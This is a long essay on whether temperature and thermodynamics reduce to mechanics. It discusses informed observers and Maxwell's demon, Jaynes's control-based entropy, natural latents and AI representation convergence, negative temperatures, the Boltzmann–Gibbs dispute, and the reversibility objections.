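Yudkowsky gives the boldest example of the view in *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition*. Someone with a glass of warm water learns the exact position and velocity of every molecule in it. Leaving quantum effects aside, Yudkowsky claims that the water is now thermodynamically cold, because this person could draw electricity from it and leave an ice cube behind.

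The idea goes back to James Clerk Maxwell, who imagined a tiny being, later called Maxwell's demon, at a door between two containers of gas. The demon lets only fast molecules pass one way and only slow ones the other, so one container heats up and the other cools. Normally the demon would generate entropy by inspecting the molecules, but Yudkowsky's demon already knows where they all are.

The laws of mechanics allow this, but they forbid two different microstates of an isolated system from turning into the same one, a consequence of Liouville's theorem. Suppose the water has four possible states and the demon's memory has four matching states. The pair then has only four possible joint states. The demon can take each of them to a state in which the water is at its coldest and the memory is unchanged, so the four joint states remain distinct. If the memory were unrelated to the water's state,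 there would be sixteen possible joint states at the start but only four with the water at its coldest, so the demon could not cool the water in every case without turning different joint states into the same one.

Cooling a quarter of a litre of water from 22 °C and freezing it would release about 106,000 joules, enough to run a 10-watt lamp for nearly three hours. The demon would need a record of at least 4 × 10²⁵ bits, which would fill about 500 billion ten-terabyte hard drives.

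A much smaller engine shows what one bit is worth. In 1929 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard imagined a box of volume V that contains a single molecule and sits in surroundings at temperature T. Someone slides a partition into the middle and finds out which half the molecule is in. The partition then serves as a piston, and the molecule pushes it towards the empty half and lifts a weight. With one molecule, the gas law gives an average pressure of kT/V. Adding up pressure times change of volume, from V/2 to V, gives the work

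W = kT ln 2,

or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K. The molecule's average energy stays the same, because heat flows in from the surroundings as the weight rises. This is the most that anyone can get from one bit.

The amount of work depends on whether the record is right, not on how confident anyone is in it. Suppose the record is right 90 per cent of the time, and the piston stops when the half where the record places the molecule has grown to 90 per cent of the box. When the record is right, the engine gains kT ln 1.8. When it is wrong, the piston squeezes the molecule from half the box into a tenth, which takes kT ln 5 of work. On average the engine gains about 0.37kT, a little over half the maximum. If the record is only a guess, the same procedure loses about 0.51kT on average. The knowledge in the argument therefore has to be a physical correlation between the record and the molecule's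 position.

Experimenters have built such engines. In 2010 Shoichi Toyabe and colleagues in Japan put a tiny plastic bead in liquid and used electric fields to make it turn as if on a spiral staircase. Random jostling sometimes knocked the bead up a step. A camera tracked the bead, and whenever it moved up, a computer changed the fields to stop it from slipping back. The bead climbed without a push from the fields, and its higher position stored about 28 per cent of the energy value of the information. In 2014 Jukka Pekola's group in Finland built a version of Szilard's engine that used a single electron, and extracted most of the maximum kT ln 2 per bit.

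These engines do not break the second law. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, so an engine that has to clear its memory for the next cycle gains nothing overall. Yudkowsky attributes the loss to acquiring the information rather than erasing it, and regards the difference as one of wording.

### The scalded finger and the boiling pot

Water whose molecular motions are known would still burn a finger if it was hot enough. Knowing the motions does not change the water's kinetic temperature. The molecules would strike the skin with the same energies as before, because a finger does not respond to each molecule individually, as the door of Maxwell's demon does. The water is cold only for a device that uses the record of its molecules' motions.

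The general definition of temperature does not make the water cold either. It sets 1/T equal to the rate at which entropy rises with energy, and a complete record gives only one value of entropy, zero, which is not enough to calculate a rate. If someone had a complete record at every energy, the entropy would always be zero, so 1/T would be zero and the water would count as infinitely hot. That result makes some sense, because a perfect engine can turn all of its heat into work only if the source is infinitely hot. Yudkowsky is right about how much work the informed person could extract, but calling the water "cold" is misleading.

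The statistician Cosma Shalizi raised a broader objection in *Paradox! Stone-Cold Paradox! Get It Before It's Warm!* (2004). If entropy is uncertainty about molecules, then water boils because someone becomes sufficiently ignorant of its molecular state. But water boiled a thousand years ago, when nobody knew it had molecules. Defenders usually reply that the relevant uncertainty belongs to an ideal observer, who knows the physics and the thermometer readings and reasons perfectly from them. Shalizi admits that he puts the objection unfairly, but he does not find this reply persuasive.

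Shalizi also argues that the ideal observer would see entropy fall. The observer measures a system and assigns probabilities to its microstates. As the system changes, the laws of classical mechanics leave the Shannon entropy of those probabilities unchanged. Then the observer measures again and updates the probabilities, which on average cannot increase the entropy. The entropy therefore stays the same or falls, and ice cubes should form by themselves in glasses of water. Shalizi says we can avoid this conclusion if we stop identifying thermodynamic entropy with anyone's uncertainty, change the laws of motion, or adopt some very strange rules of inference. He prefers the first option.

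In practice, a new measurement barely changes the entropy an observer assigns. A thermometer reading accurate to one part in a thousand supplies about ten bits, while the entropy of a glass of water is about 10²⁶ bits. A more serious problem is that the assigned entropy does not rise between measurements, although the measured entropy rises when ice melts in warm water. This is a strong objection to defining entropy by everything an observer could infer, including from past measurements. It does not affect a version of the view in which entropy depends only on a few chosen quantities.

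### What an experimenter can control

Jaynes held this more careful version of the view. In 1965 he wrote that the number of microstates that fit a macrostate measures both a person's ignorance and, more objectively, an experimenter's degree of control. When someone repeats an experiment at the same pressure and volume, the molecules start in a different arrangement each time, and the entropy measures how wide the range of those arrangements is.

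Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, illustrated this with an invented case in which argon is a mixture of two gases, A1 and A2, that behave identically in every experiment possible today. If a bottle of A1 and a bottle of A2 mix, a present-day chemist sees argon mixing with argon and calculates no change in entropy. Then someone discovers an element, which Jaynes called Whifnium, that lets A2 through but blocks A1, so chemists can separate the two gases. Even if every atom follows the same path as in the earlier mixing, they now calculate that mixing half a mole of each gas raises the entropy by R ln 2, where R is Boltzmann's constant times the number of molecules in a mole.

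The extra entropy corresponds to real work. A2 passes freely through a Whifnium piston, but A1 pushes against it and does work as it expands into the whole volume. A second piston, which blocks only A2, does the same for the other gas. At 300 K the two pistons together yield RT ln 2, or about 1,730 joules. A chemist who doesn't know that there are two gases sees heat flow in from the surroundings and turn entirely into work while the argon stays the same, which looks like a violation of the second law. Jaynes concluded that the law forbids only entropy decreases that someone can reliably produce by changing the chosen quantities. An apparent violation is a reason to look for an overlooked quantity.

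Jaynes rejected the charge that this makes entropy subjective. He pointed out that the number of fish someone catches is an objective fact, even though it depends on how much that person knows about fish. His 1965 paper gives the real example of a crystal of Rochelle salt, which an experimenter can describe by its temperature, pressure and volume, or by its temperature, strain and electric polarization. These descriptions give different entropies, so asking for the crystal's entropy is meaningless without specifying the description.

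But the argon example does not make temperature relative in the same way. The entropy of mixing is R ln 2 at every temperature, so it does not affect the derivative of entropy with respect to energy, and both chemists find the same temperature. A choice of variables can change the temperature when one part of a body exchanges energy with the rest so slowly that an experimenter may treat it separately, but the rate of exchange is still a property of the body.

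Jaynes's version also accounts for the boiling pot. A flame, a metal pot and the surrounding air do not respond to individual molecules any more than a finger does, so the large-scale quantities matter whether or not anyone is there. Shalizi's notes on *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* describe a derivation that fits this reading. It derives quantities such as a small system's temperature from the entropy of its environment, without reference to anyone's beliefs.

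Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg suggested another way temperature could depend on the experimenter. They thought a body has a definite temperature only in contact with a large heat bath, where its energy fluctuates. Isolating the body would fix its energy but leave no way to determine its temperature. Léon Rosenfeld expressed this as ΔE Δ(1/T) ≥ k, by analogy with Heisenberg's uncertainty relation for position and momentum.

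Uffink and van Lith-van Dis (2013), in *Thermodynamic uncertainty relations*, accept some versions of the formula as valid but reject the conclusion. The energy of a simple gas is (3/2)NkT, so anyone who knows the energy exactly also knows the temperature exactly. For a gas in a heat bath, the energy has a spread of √(3N/2) kT, which produces a spread of √(2/(3N))/T in 1/T. The product of the two spreads is k for any number of molecules. The size of each spread depends on the size of the sample, not on the choice of what to observe.

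On Jaynes's account, mechanics can still be fundamental in existence, since pistons and chemists also consist of particles. It is less clearly fundamental in derivation, because anyone who derives the laws of heat must also state which quantities count. Defenders of contextual emergence say mechanics leaves out a similar condition. Jaynes adds that the choice of quantities matters because it determines how much work someone can extract.

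### Summaries that different observers share

People agree closely about temperature, which would be surprising if each observer could choose any set of quantities. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) describe mathematically when agreement is guaranteed. They imagine two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about what they can observe but may use different hidden variables. A hidden variable, or latent, is a quantity that is not directly observed but is used in a model to explain observations.

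Alice and Bob divide their observations into parts, X₁ to Xₙ. For a gas in equilibrium, each part could be the microstate of one large chunk. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, the parts tell an observer nothing more about each other. In symbols, P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** an observer can leave out any one part and still learn as much about Λ from the rest.

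Temperature meets both conditions, at least approximately. Someone who knows the temperature of a gas learns almost nothing about the molecules in one corner by examining those in another. Every chunk has the same temperature, so it can still be found if any one chunk is left out. The position of a single molecule fails the redundancy condition, because that information is lost if the chunk containing the molecule is left out.

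Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, she can express it in terms of any latent Bob uses that also satisfies mediation. Bob's latent must contain anything two parts have in common, or the parts would still be informative about each other given that latent. Alice's latent can be found from different parts, so it is something they have in common, and Bob's latent must contain it. They also prove the converse. Bob could use a record of all the parts except one as his latent, so Alice's must be recoverable from every such record, which is the redundancy condition.

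These results also hold approximately, with an error that depends on the size of the parts. If two people each toss a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, they will almost certainly agree on which side came up more often after 1,000 tosses each, but only about 54 per cent of the time after three. A large chunk of gas likewise gives the temperature far more exactly than a small one.

Wentworth's broader claim, the natural abstraction hypothesis, is that the physical world has many such summaries and that very different minds will come to use them. His main physical example is an isolated gas observed at two times. Each collision in air multiplies a small error in a molecule's path by more than a hundred. A molecule collides about ten times in one and a half nanoseconds, which multiplies the error by at least 10²⁰. Very soon, any observer, human or alien, can predict the gas only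 from its volume, its number of molecules and the quantities that collisions leave unchanged, such as its total energy.

The laws of motion preserve the other information, but chaos makes it useless to anyone whose measurements are even slightly inexact. Yudkowsky's perfectly informed observer would not need the summary, but for any observer that could actually exist, the gas largely determines which summary is worth keeping.

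### How free is the choice?

Critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis reply that the gas does not determine how it should be summarized. Somebody has to choose how to group the microstates, a procedure called coarse-graining, and different groupings give different large-scale quantities. The mathematics does not remove this choice, because Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide the observations and on what to expect from them. They also point out that some sets of observations have no natural latent.

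The critics are right that the theorem cannot show that all minds will share the same concepts. It shows only which concepts two observers can translate if they already agree about a good deal. But their objection is weaker for temperature than for entropy, because the size of the cells affects the entropy but not the temperature. Some groupings are also better than others. A physicist could group the microstates of a gas by whether a particular molecule is in the left half of the box, but could not use this grouping to predict pressure or the flow of heat. Jaynes allowed experimenters to choose their quantities freely, but he expected a second law only for sets of quantities connected by reproducible relations such as the gas law, and which sets are connected in this way is a fact about nature.

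### Whether AI models converge

Researchers can also study the question by training different learners separately and comparing the summaries they form. An AI model turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a long list of numbers called a representation. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some models learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as evidence that minds converge on common concepts. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues added support by translating one text model's representations into another's without any matching pairs to learn from.

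Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that two common practices make large models look more alike than they are. The first is using certain measures that compare the overall shape of two sets of representations. Their scores rise by chance when the lists of numbers are long compared with how many inputs the researchers test. The second is comparing every layer of one model with every layer of another and reporting the best match. Two models with 30 layers each give 900 comparisons, so deeper models get higher scores even if they have nothing in common.

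To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs, so that a photograph of a dog might be paired with a caption about a ship, and measured how high the scores rose by chance. They also repeated the search for the best layer on the shuffled data. After this correction, most of the convergence in overall shape disappeared, but image and text models still overlapped in which inputs were close neighbours. Chance affects this measure much less, because unrelated models would share only about 1 per cent of the ten nearest neighbours among 1,001 inputs, however long their lists of numbers are.

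The same inputs were neighbours in different models, but the distances between them differed. Early thermometers were similar, in that mercury and alcohol thermometers usually put two baths in the same order but gave different values for the size of the difference. Physicists needed Thomson's theory of engines, not just more thermometers, to settle how large the difference was.

Even the agreement about neighbours is disputed. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) tested models on larger sets of inputs, found that the overlap between neighbours collapsed, and inferred that models share only a coarse structure. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes at least part of the collapse to the method, because an input's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a larger set, so the test requires agreement on finer details. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects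 that Gröger and colleagues compared a local measure of which inputs are related with global measures that depend on numerical distances, so the difference in results need not come from scale.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) observes that there is also no consensus on what the models would be converging to. The world is one candidate, but most of these models learned from photographs that people chose to take and text that people chose to write. Two such models could agree because they learned from the same human habits of description. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis than the behaviour of a gas, where collisions wipe out the same details for every observer. A better test would be to train models separately on raw measurements of physical systems, with no human labels, and check whether each comes to represent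 temperature.

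## One temperature in gases, magnets and light

People who use the gas as an example of reduction often shorten it to "temperature is mean kinetic energy". In *Statistical Mechanics of Systems with Negative Temperature*, Baldovin, Iubini and colleagues (2021) complain that even good books on the philosophy of science present this as the bridge law between mechanics and thermodynamics, although it holds only for a special class of systems, such as simple gases.

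The electrons that carry current in copper are one exception. Under quantum mechanics, they cannot all occupy the slowest states, so they keep an average kinetic energy of about 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules however cold the metal gets. That is more than a hundred times the average for a gas molecule at 300 K, but a copper wire and the air around it can both be at 300 K. A defender of the short statement could restrict it to whole atoms and molecules. Systems whose relevant energy has nothing to do with motion are harder to accommodate.

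### A hundred spins

Some atomic nuclei act as tiny magnets, a property physicists call spin. In a magnetic field, a nucleus of the simplest kind has two states. It points either along the field, which gives the lower energy, or against it, which takes an extra energy ε. Take N such spins and set the lower energy at 0. If n of them point against the field (physicists call these spins excited), the total energy is nε, and the number of microstates is the number of ways to choose which n spins they are:

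W = N! / [n! (N − n)!].

Exciting one more spin multiplies W by (N − n)/(n + 1). For large numbers this is nearly (N − n)/n, so an extra energy ε raises the entropy by k ln((N − n)/n). Dividing the rise in entropy by the rise in energy gives

1/T = (k/ε) ln((N − n)/n).

A sample of 100 spins with 25 excited has about 2.4 × 10²³ microstates. Exciting a 26th spin would nearly triple that number, and the formula gives T ≈ 0.91 ε/k. With 50 excited spins, W reaches its maximum of about 10²⁹. A little more energy barely changes W, so 1/T is zero and the temperature is infinite. With 75 excited spins, W is again 2.4 × 10²³, but extra energy now reduces it, because there are fewer ways to choose the spins that stay in the lower state. The formula gives T ≈ −0.91 ε/k.

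A negative temperature is hotter than any positive one. If the sample with 75 excited spins touches the sample with 25, and an energy ε passes from the first to the second, the number of microstates rises by a factor of about 2.9 for each sample and about 8 for the pair. Both samples gain entropy, whereas when heat flows between ordinary bodies, the hot one loses entropy and the cold one gains more. From coldest to hottest, temperatures therefore run from just above zero up to infinity, and then from minus infinity up to just below zero. The jump from infinity to minus infinity comes from using T as the measure, since 1/T passes smoothly through zero. Baldovin and colleagues think T is used because early thermodynamics used it, not for any fundamental reason.

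A gas in a box cannot reach a negative temperature, because more energy always gives its molecules more ways to move. Only a system with an upper limit on its energy can. It also has to stay isolated from ordinary matter, which would otherwise take energy from it until both reached the same positive temperature.

### Experiments below zero

Edward Purcell and Robert Pound produced a negative temperature in 1951, in a crystal of lithium fluoride. In a pure crystal of this kind, the nuclear spins take about a hundred-thousandth of a second to reach equilibrium with one another, but several minutes to reach it with the rest of the crystal. For those minutes they have their own temperature. Purcell and Pound let the spins settle in a strong magnetic field and then reversed the field faster than the spins could follow. Each spin kept its direction, so those that had pointed along the old field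 now pointed against the new one. In the formula, n and N − n change places, and T becomes −T. Over the next few minutes the spins lost their extra energy to the crystal.

For a fluorine nucleus in a field of 0.6 tesla at room temperature, ε is about four millionths of kT, so the shares of nuclei in the two states differ by about two in a million. This imbalance was enough to put the spins near −300 K while the crystal's atoms vibrated as they do at +300 K.

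Other systems have reached negative temperatures since. In silver at very low positive temperatures, neighbouring nuclear spins tend to point in opposite directions, but at negative temperatures experimenters found regions where they line up. In the 1940s Lars Onsager predicted that at high energy, whirlpools in a flat layer of fluid would gather into two clusters, one for each direction of rotation, and that this state would have a negative temperature. Two groups have seen such clusters in superfluids, which flow without friction.

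Braun, Ronzheimer and colleagues (2012), in *Negative Absolute Temperature for Motional Degrees of Freedom*, did the same with moving atoms. They cooled about 110,000 potassium atoms and held them in an optical lattice, a regular pattern of laser light with hollows where atoms can sit. In a lattice, the possible kinetic energies form separate bands because of quantum mechanics, so atoms that stay in the lowest band have a maximum kinetic energy. The other forms of energy also needed an upper limit, which required atoms that attract one another and a trap that pushes them outwards. This combination would make an ordinary cold gas unstable.

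To reach a negative temperature, Braun and colleagues first deepened the lattice until each atom stayed in its own hollow. They switched the force between the atoms from repulsion to attraction, reversed the trap, and then made the lattice shallow enough for the atoms to move again. Images taken 7 milliseconds after release showed sharp peaks at the highest kinetic energy in the band. The energy distribution fitted a temperature of −2.2 J/k, where J is the energy associated with hopping between neighbouring hollows. A comparison sample, prepared the same way but without the reversal, gave +2.7 J/k. With the best trap settings, the negative-temperature state stayed ordered for more than 600 milliseconds.

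This result is stronger evidence against the short statement than spin temperature is. Someone could dismiss spin temperature as a different use of the word, but these atoms were moving. They had nearly as much kinetic energy as the band allowed, yet their temperature was below zero, so temperature cannot be proportional to mean kinetic energy in every system of moving particles.

### Which microstates to count

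All these negative values depend on counting the microstates at a given energy. Dunkel and Hilbert argue in *Inconsistent thermostatistics and negative absolute temperatures* (2013 preprint, published 2014) that this count, usually credited to Boltzmann, is the wrong one. They prefer an entropy that Josiah Willard Gibbs derived in 1902, which counts every microstate at or below the given energy. That number cannot fall as energy rises, so the temperature is always positive. With this count, the hundred spins have a temperature of about 0.9 ε/k with 25 excited, about 7 ε/k with 50, and several million ε/k with 75.

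Dunkel and Hilbert's main argument is that an entropy should also give the right pressure. For a single quantum particle of energy E in a one-dimensional box of length L, the force on the wall is 2E/L, which follows from how the energy depends on the length. The Gibbs entropy gives kT = 2E and the correct force. The Boltzmann entropy gives kT = −2E and a force of −2E/L, which has the wrong sign. Dunkel and Hilbert do not doubt the data of Braun and colleagues, but they think the fitted number is an effective parameter rather than the absolute temperature.

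They are right about the particle in the box, but for a gas with very many molecules the two entropies give practically the same temperature. When the energy has an upper limit, the Gibbs entropy has a more serious defect. Daan Frenkel and Patrick Warren replied in *Gibbs, Boltzmann, and negative temperatures* (2014) that it does not give bodies in thermal equilibrium the same temperature. If the sample of 100 spins with 75 excited is put in contact with 1,000 spins with 750 excited, no energy passes between them on average. Their Boltzmann temperatures are equal, but the Gibbs temperature of the larger sample is more than 10⁵⁸ ε/k. A supporter of Gibbs can say that his entropy applies only to isolated systems, but Frenkel and Warren find this a very narrow idea of temperature. They have the better case, since thermodynamic temperature is by definition the quantity that is equal in equilibrium.

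An experiment from the 1950s supports them. Anatole Abragam and Warren Proctor brought two sets of nuclear spins into contact, one at zero energy and the other at its maximum. The sets ended up with equal energy. According to Baldovin and colleagues, Douglas Abraham and Oliver Penrose later showed that the Boltzmann entropy predicts this result, while the Gibbs entropy predicts arbitrarily large fluctuations in how the two sets divide the energy.

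For very large systems, *On the dispute between Boltzmann and Gibbs entropy* (2016) proves that the two temperatures agree wherever Boltzmann's is positive, and that the Gibbs temperature is infinite wherever Boltzmann's is negative. The Gibbs temperature is therefore infinite both for a large sample with 60 per cent of its spins excited and for one with 90 per cent. The question is more open for small systems. Ferrari (2015), in *Boltzmann vs Gibbs*, calculated that for some measurable quantities the two predictions differ by an amount that shrinks only as 1/√N, which for 10,000 atoms is of the order of 1 per cent. *Taking the temperature of quantum many-body scars* (2025) cites a 2024 proposal by Ananth Govind Rajan to remove the inconsistencies, while keeping negative temperatures, by changing the range of energies over which microstates are counted.

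The remaining critics mostly dispute that these systems are in equilibrium. The physicist Quanmin Guo (2019), in *Negative Absolute Temperatures*, argues that no reversible process leads to such a state, and that negative values appear only when physicists misapply thermodynamics to an irreversible process. But a stirred cup of tea also reached its state irreversibly, and it has a temperature once it settles. Henning Struchtrup treats negative temperature as a measure of how far a system is from equilibrium. The spins in lithium fluoride do eventually reach equilibrium with the crystal, but this takes roughly ten million times as long as reaching equilibrium with one another, so by that standard they are closer to equilibrium than most cups of tea.

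### The temperature of light

The walls of an oven constantly emit and absorb radiation. When the oven reaches a steady temperature, the radiation inside settles into a spectrum that depends only on that temperature and not on what the walls are made of. This radiation has an energy E = aVT⁴ and an entropy S = (4/3)aVT³, where V is the volume and a is a constant of nature. Raising the temperature by a small amount dT adds 4aVT³ dT to the energy and 4aVT² dT to the entropy. The increase in entropy divided by the increase in energy is 1/T, as the general definition of temperature requires.

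Light consists of photons, which have no mass and all travel at the same speed. Counting a photon's energy as kinetic doesn't save the short statement, even though the average photon in the oven has an energy proportional to T. That average is about 2.7kT, compared with 1.5kT for a gas molecule, and heating the oven also creates photons. Going from 300 K to 600 K doubles the average energy of a photon and multiplies the number of photons by eight, so the energy of the radiation rises sixteenfold, while that of a simple gas only doubles. The average energy of the photons in a beam doesn't determine a temperature either. Photons from a green laser pointer have the average energy of radiation at 10,000 K, but they nearly all have the same energy, so their spectrum is nothing like that of an oven.

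Spins, a simple gas and radiation can be in equilibrium with one another. At a common temperature of 0.91 ε/k, the average energy is 0.25ε for a spin, 1.37ε for a gas molecule and 2.46ε for a photon. No net energy flows between them, although these averages differ by a factor of up to ten. Adding the same small amount of energy to any of the three would multiply its number of microstates by the same factor.

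### One reduction or several?

John Bickle, who favours reduction, argued in 1998 that such examples of multiple realization cannot be an obstacle to it, because even in one box of gas countless microstates produce the same temperature, and everyone agrees that temperature reduces there. Te Vrugt and colleagues reply that he assumes the reduction in dispute, and that his account of it covers only gases. The microstates of the gas also share a mean kinetic energy, so they are an easier case for reduction than a gas and a magnet.

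Jaegwon Kim proposed a separate reduction for each kind of system, so temperature might be mean kinetic energy in a gas and something else in radiation. He accepted that the general property then loses its scientific standing, and wrote that a property realized in such varied ways is "unfit to figure in laws".

Paul Needham objects, in an argument te Vrugt and colleagues repeat, that this leaves out something physicists know. A box of gas can be in equilibrium with the radiation around it because the two have the same temperature. If the gas has only a gas temperature and the radiation only a radiation temperature, they share no property that could explain why no heat flows between them.

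Kim's supporters could answer that physicists can find the equilibrium from the lower level alone, by working out which division of energy between the gas and the radiation gives the most microstates overall. That is true, but at that division ∂S/∂E is the same in both, so the two systems still share a property. Without a common property, each pair of systems would need its own explanation, and ten kinds of system would need 45. It would also look like a coincidence that two bodies in equilibrium with a third are always in equilibrium with each other. Needham's argument therefore succeeds against a set of wholly separate reductions.

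In 2001 Lenny Clapp defended identifying a higher-level property with a disjunction, a list of its realizers joined by "or". A body would be at 300 K if it is a gas with a certain mean kinetic energy, or radiation with a certain spectrum, or a set of spins with a certain share excited, and so on. The gas and the radiation would then have a property in common, and someone who does not share Fodor's objection to laws containing "or" may accept this. The weakness is that the list is open-ended. No such list included potassium atoms in an optical lattice before Braun and colleagues cooled them. Physicists knew what to add because they already had a general definition of temperature, which makes the list unnecessary.

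In 2013, Tarun Menon and Craig Callender instead called temperature a "multiply realizable functional kind", meaning that something is a temperature because of the role it plays, just as anything that keeps time is a clock, whether it contains a pendulum or a quartz crystal. They added that if reduction excludes properties of this sort, the reduction of thermodynamics cannot begin. Te Vrugt, Needham and Schmitz agree, and conclude that thermodynamics may not be reducible. They consider the objection that a good definition of reduction has to include clear cases such as thermodynamics, just as a good definition of science has to include physics. They answer that physics is a clear case of a science, but too many people doubt that thermodynamics is reducible for it to count as a clear case of reduction.

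That is a fair answer about the word "reduction", but it leaves open whether facts about molecules, spins and photons explain why gases, magnets and light each have something that plays the role of temperature. If they do, the functional view is compatible with much of what reductionists wanted.

### A reduction or a restatement?

The equation 1/T = ∂S/∂E applies to all these systems, so it is the obvious candidate for a general reduction of temperature. But it also holds in ordinary thermodynamics, where physicists calculate entropy from measurements of heat. Rudolf Clausius, who introduced entropy in the nineteenth century, could have written it without believing in atoms. When entropy is understood this way, the equation relates temperature to another thermodynamic quantity but doesn't reduce it to anything more fundamental.

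The reduction comes from S = k ln W, which Baldovin and colleagues call the more general bridge law. A physicist who knows a system's possible energies can use this law to calculate the system's temperature without a thermometer, as in the example of the hundred spins, and to derive the role temperature plays in equilibrium.

This bridge law is a factual claim, not merely a restatement of the role of temperature, because it can fail. *Negative specific heats* (2025) describes it as almost miraculous that the entropy measured from heat and the entropy obtained by counting agree in equilibrium, at least when the parts of a system interact mainly with others nearby. The two can differ in a system kept steadily out of equilibrium, such as a metal bar heated at one end and cooled at the other. Nagel's account of gases also works best when the bridge law is treated as a factual claim.

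Nagel also wanted a reducing theory to improve the theory it reduces, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and counting microstates has improved thermodynamics. Kelvin and Planck stated the second law as a ban on engines that turn heat from a single source entirely into work. But a source at a negative temperature gains entropy when it gives up heat, so such an engine is possible. In 1956 Norman Ramsey amended the law to allow heat to turn entirely into work at negative temperatures, but to forbid work from turning entirely into heat. Preparing the source takes more work than the engine returns, so there is no net gain of energy.

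Having one rule for positive temperatures and the opposite rule for negative ones is awkward. Bauer (2026), in *Work extraction from a single negative-temperature bath*, avoids this by giving the engine a temperature too. He imagines many copies of the engine that exchange energy, and assigns it the temperature of their most probable distribution. An engine at its lowest energy is then extremely cold. In Bauer's simulations, when an engine with 50 evenly spaced energy levels is in contact with a source at a negative temperature, its energy rises towards its maximum. Extracting work is then a flow of heat from hot to cold, which the second law allows.

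For classical systems whose energy varies smoothly with the positions and momenta of their parts, the connection with mechanics is closer still. In the 1990s Hans Henrik Rugh found a mechanical quantity whose average equals 1/kT. For a large system it is approximately

1/kT ≈ ⟨∇²H⟩ / ⟨|∇H|²⟩,

where H is the energy, ∇H measures how steeply it changes as the positions and momenta change, and ∇²H measures how sharply it curves. For a simple gas the formula gives back ⟨KE⟩ = (3/2)kT. It also works for systems in which kinetic energy has an upper limit, and there it can be negative. Someone could in principle calculate the temperature by following a single system for long enough, provided that it passes through all the microstates available to it in the right proportions. The formula does not cover two-state spins, whose energy changes in steps.

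Ehmann (2022), in *Reducing Thermodynamics to Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics*, finds a difficulty even for the gas. Boltzmann's approach divides the possible microstates into a finite number of regions, one for each macrostate. Its temperature stays constant while the microstate moves within a region and jumps when it crosses a border, whereas thermodynamic temperature changes continuously. Two slightly different thermodynamic temperatures can therefore belong to the same region, so thermodynamic temperature does not supervene on Boltzmann's version of it. Ehmann presents this as a reason to refine the model rather than give up on reduction. The jumps can be far too small to measure, and anyone who follows Schaffner in accepting approximate derivations can accept them. The argument also does not show that temperature fails to supervene on the microstates themselves. Frigg (2008), in *A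 Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics*, lists the dependence of macrostates on microstates among the basic assumptions of Boltzmann's approach.

A better reason for doubt is that mechanics does not determine which microstates to count. For the same hundred spins with the same energies, Boltzmann's entropy gives a temperature of −0.91 ε/k and Gibbs's gives several million ε/k. The strongest argument for Boltzmann's is that it makes temperatures equal in equilibrium, and that requirement comes from thermodynamics. Physicists therefore used temperature's role in thermodynamics to choose the lower-level quantity that corresponds to it. This is no more circular than Nagel's use of the gas law to find the bridge law for gases, because the chosen quantity then has to pass other tests, such as predicting how Abragam and Proctor's spins would share their energy. But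 1/T = ∂S/∂E reduces temperature only with the help of a rule for counting microstates, and it reduces temperature to the way the number of possible microstates changes with energy, whatever the system is made of.

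## Whether the second law and phase transitions follow from mechanics

Counting microstates gives the temperature of a body in equilibrium. Deriving thermodynamics from mechanics is harder when the body is changing, and two kinds of change cause most of the dispute. One is the one-way approach to equilibrium, as when milk spreads through tea and never separates out again. The other is a phase transition, such as boiling, in which a substance changes abruptly at a particular temperature.

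People use "the second law" for two claims about one-way change, which the philosopher Katie Robertson separates in *Time, and Time Again*, an essay for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science. The second law itself is that a body cannot pass from one equilibrium state to another with lower entropy unless something in its surroundings changes to compensate. The "minus first law", which Harvey Brown and Jos Uffink proposed in 2001, is that an isolated body will reach equilibrium. Most arguments about reversibility concern the minus first law. Most writers accept that some derivation of the second law from microscopic laws works, but they disagree about what it has to assume. Deutsch thinks physicists cannot derive the second law from microscopic laws.

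### Reversal and recurrence

Suppose a gas fills the left half of a box and someone removes the partition. The gas soon spreads through the whole box. If every molecule's velocity were then exactly reversed, each molecule would retrace its path, and the gas would gather in the left half again. Newton's laws allow this because they hold equally well for motion run backwards. Reversing the velocities does not change the entropy, since a macrostate and its reversed counterpart have equally many microstates. So for every possible motion in which entropy rises, there is another in which it falls by the same amount. Josef Loschmidt put this objection to Boltzmann in 1876. It shows that nobody can prove from the laws of motion alone that entropy always rises.

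Boltzmann seemed to have done so four years earlier. But his proof assumed that the velocities of two molecules are unrelated just before they collide, without assuming the same just after. This asymmetry gave his result its direction in time. Sticker (2026), in *The Architecture of Inter-Level Representation*, counts this assumption among the things that time-symmetric mechanics cannot supply.

Experimenters can carry out something like Loschmidt's reversal. In 1950 Erwin Hahn started a set of nuclear spins turning in step in a magnetic field. The field varied slightly from place to place, so some spins turned faster than others and they soon pointed in all directions. A radio pulse then put the fast spins as far behind as they had been ahead. After an equal interval the spins came back into step and gave off a signal, called a spin echo, because their apparent disorder had preserved information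 about the earlier order.

The second objection comes from a theorem of Henri Poincaré. An isolated mechanical system confined to a limited space will eventually return arbitrarily close to almost any state it starts in. In 1896 Ernst Zermelo pointed out that entropy therefore cannot keep rising forever. Frigg reports Boltzmann's estimate that a cubic centimetre of air would take about 10 to the power 10¹⁹ seconds to return. The universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old, so nobody will see it happen. As Frigg says, this explains why experience never contradicts the second law but does not remove the conflict in principle. A gas with infinitely many molecules would never return, but that does not resolve the conflict either, because real gases have a finite number.

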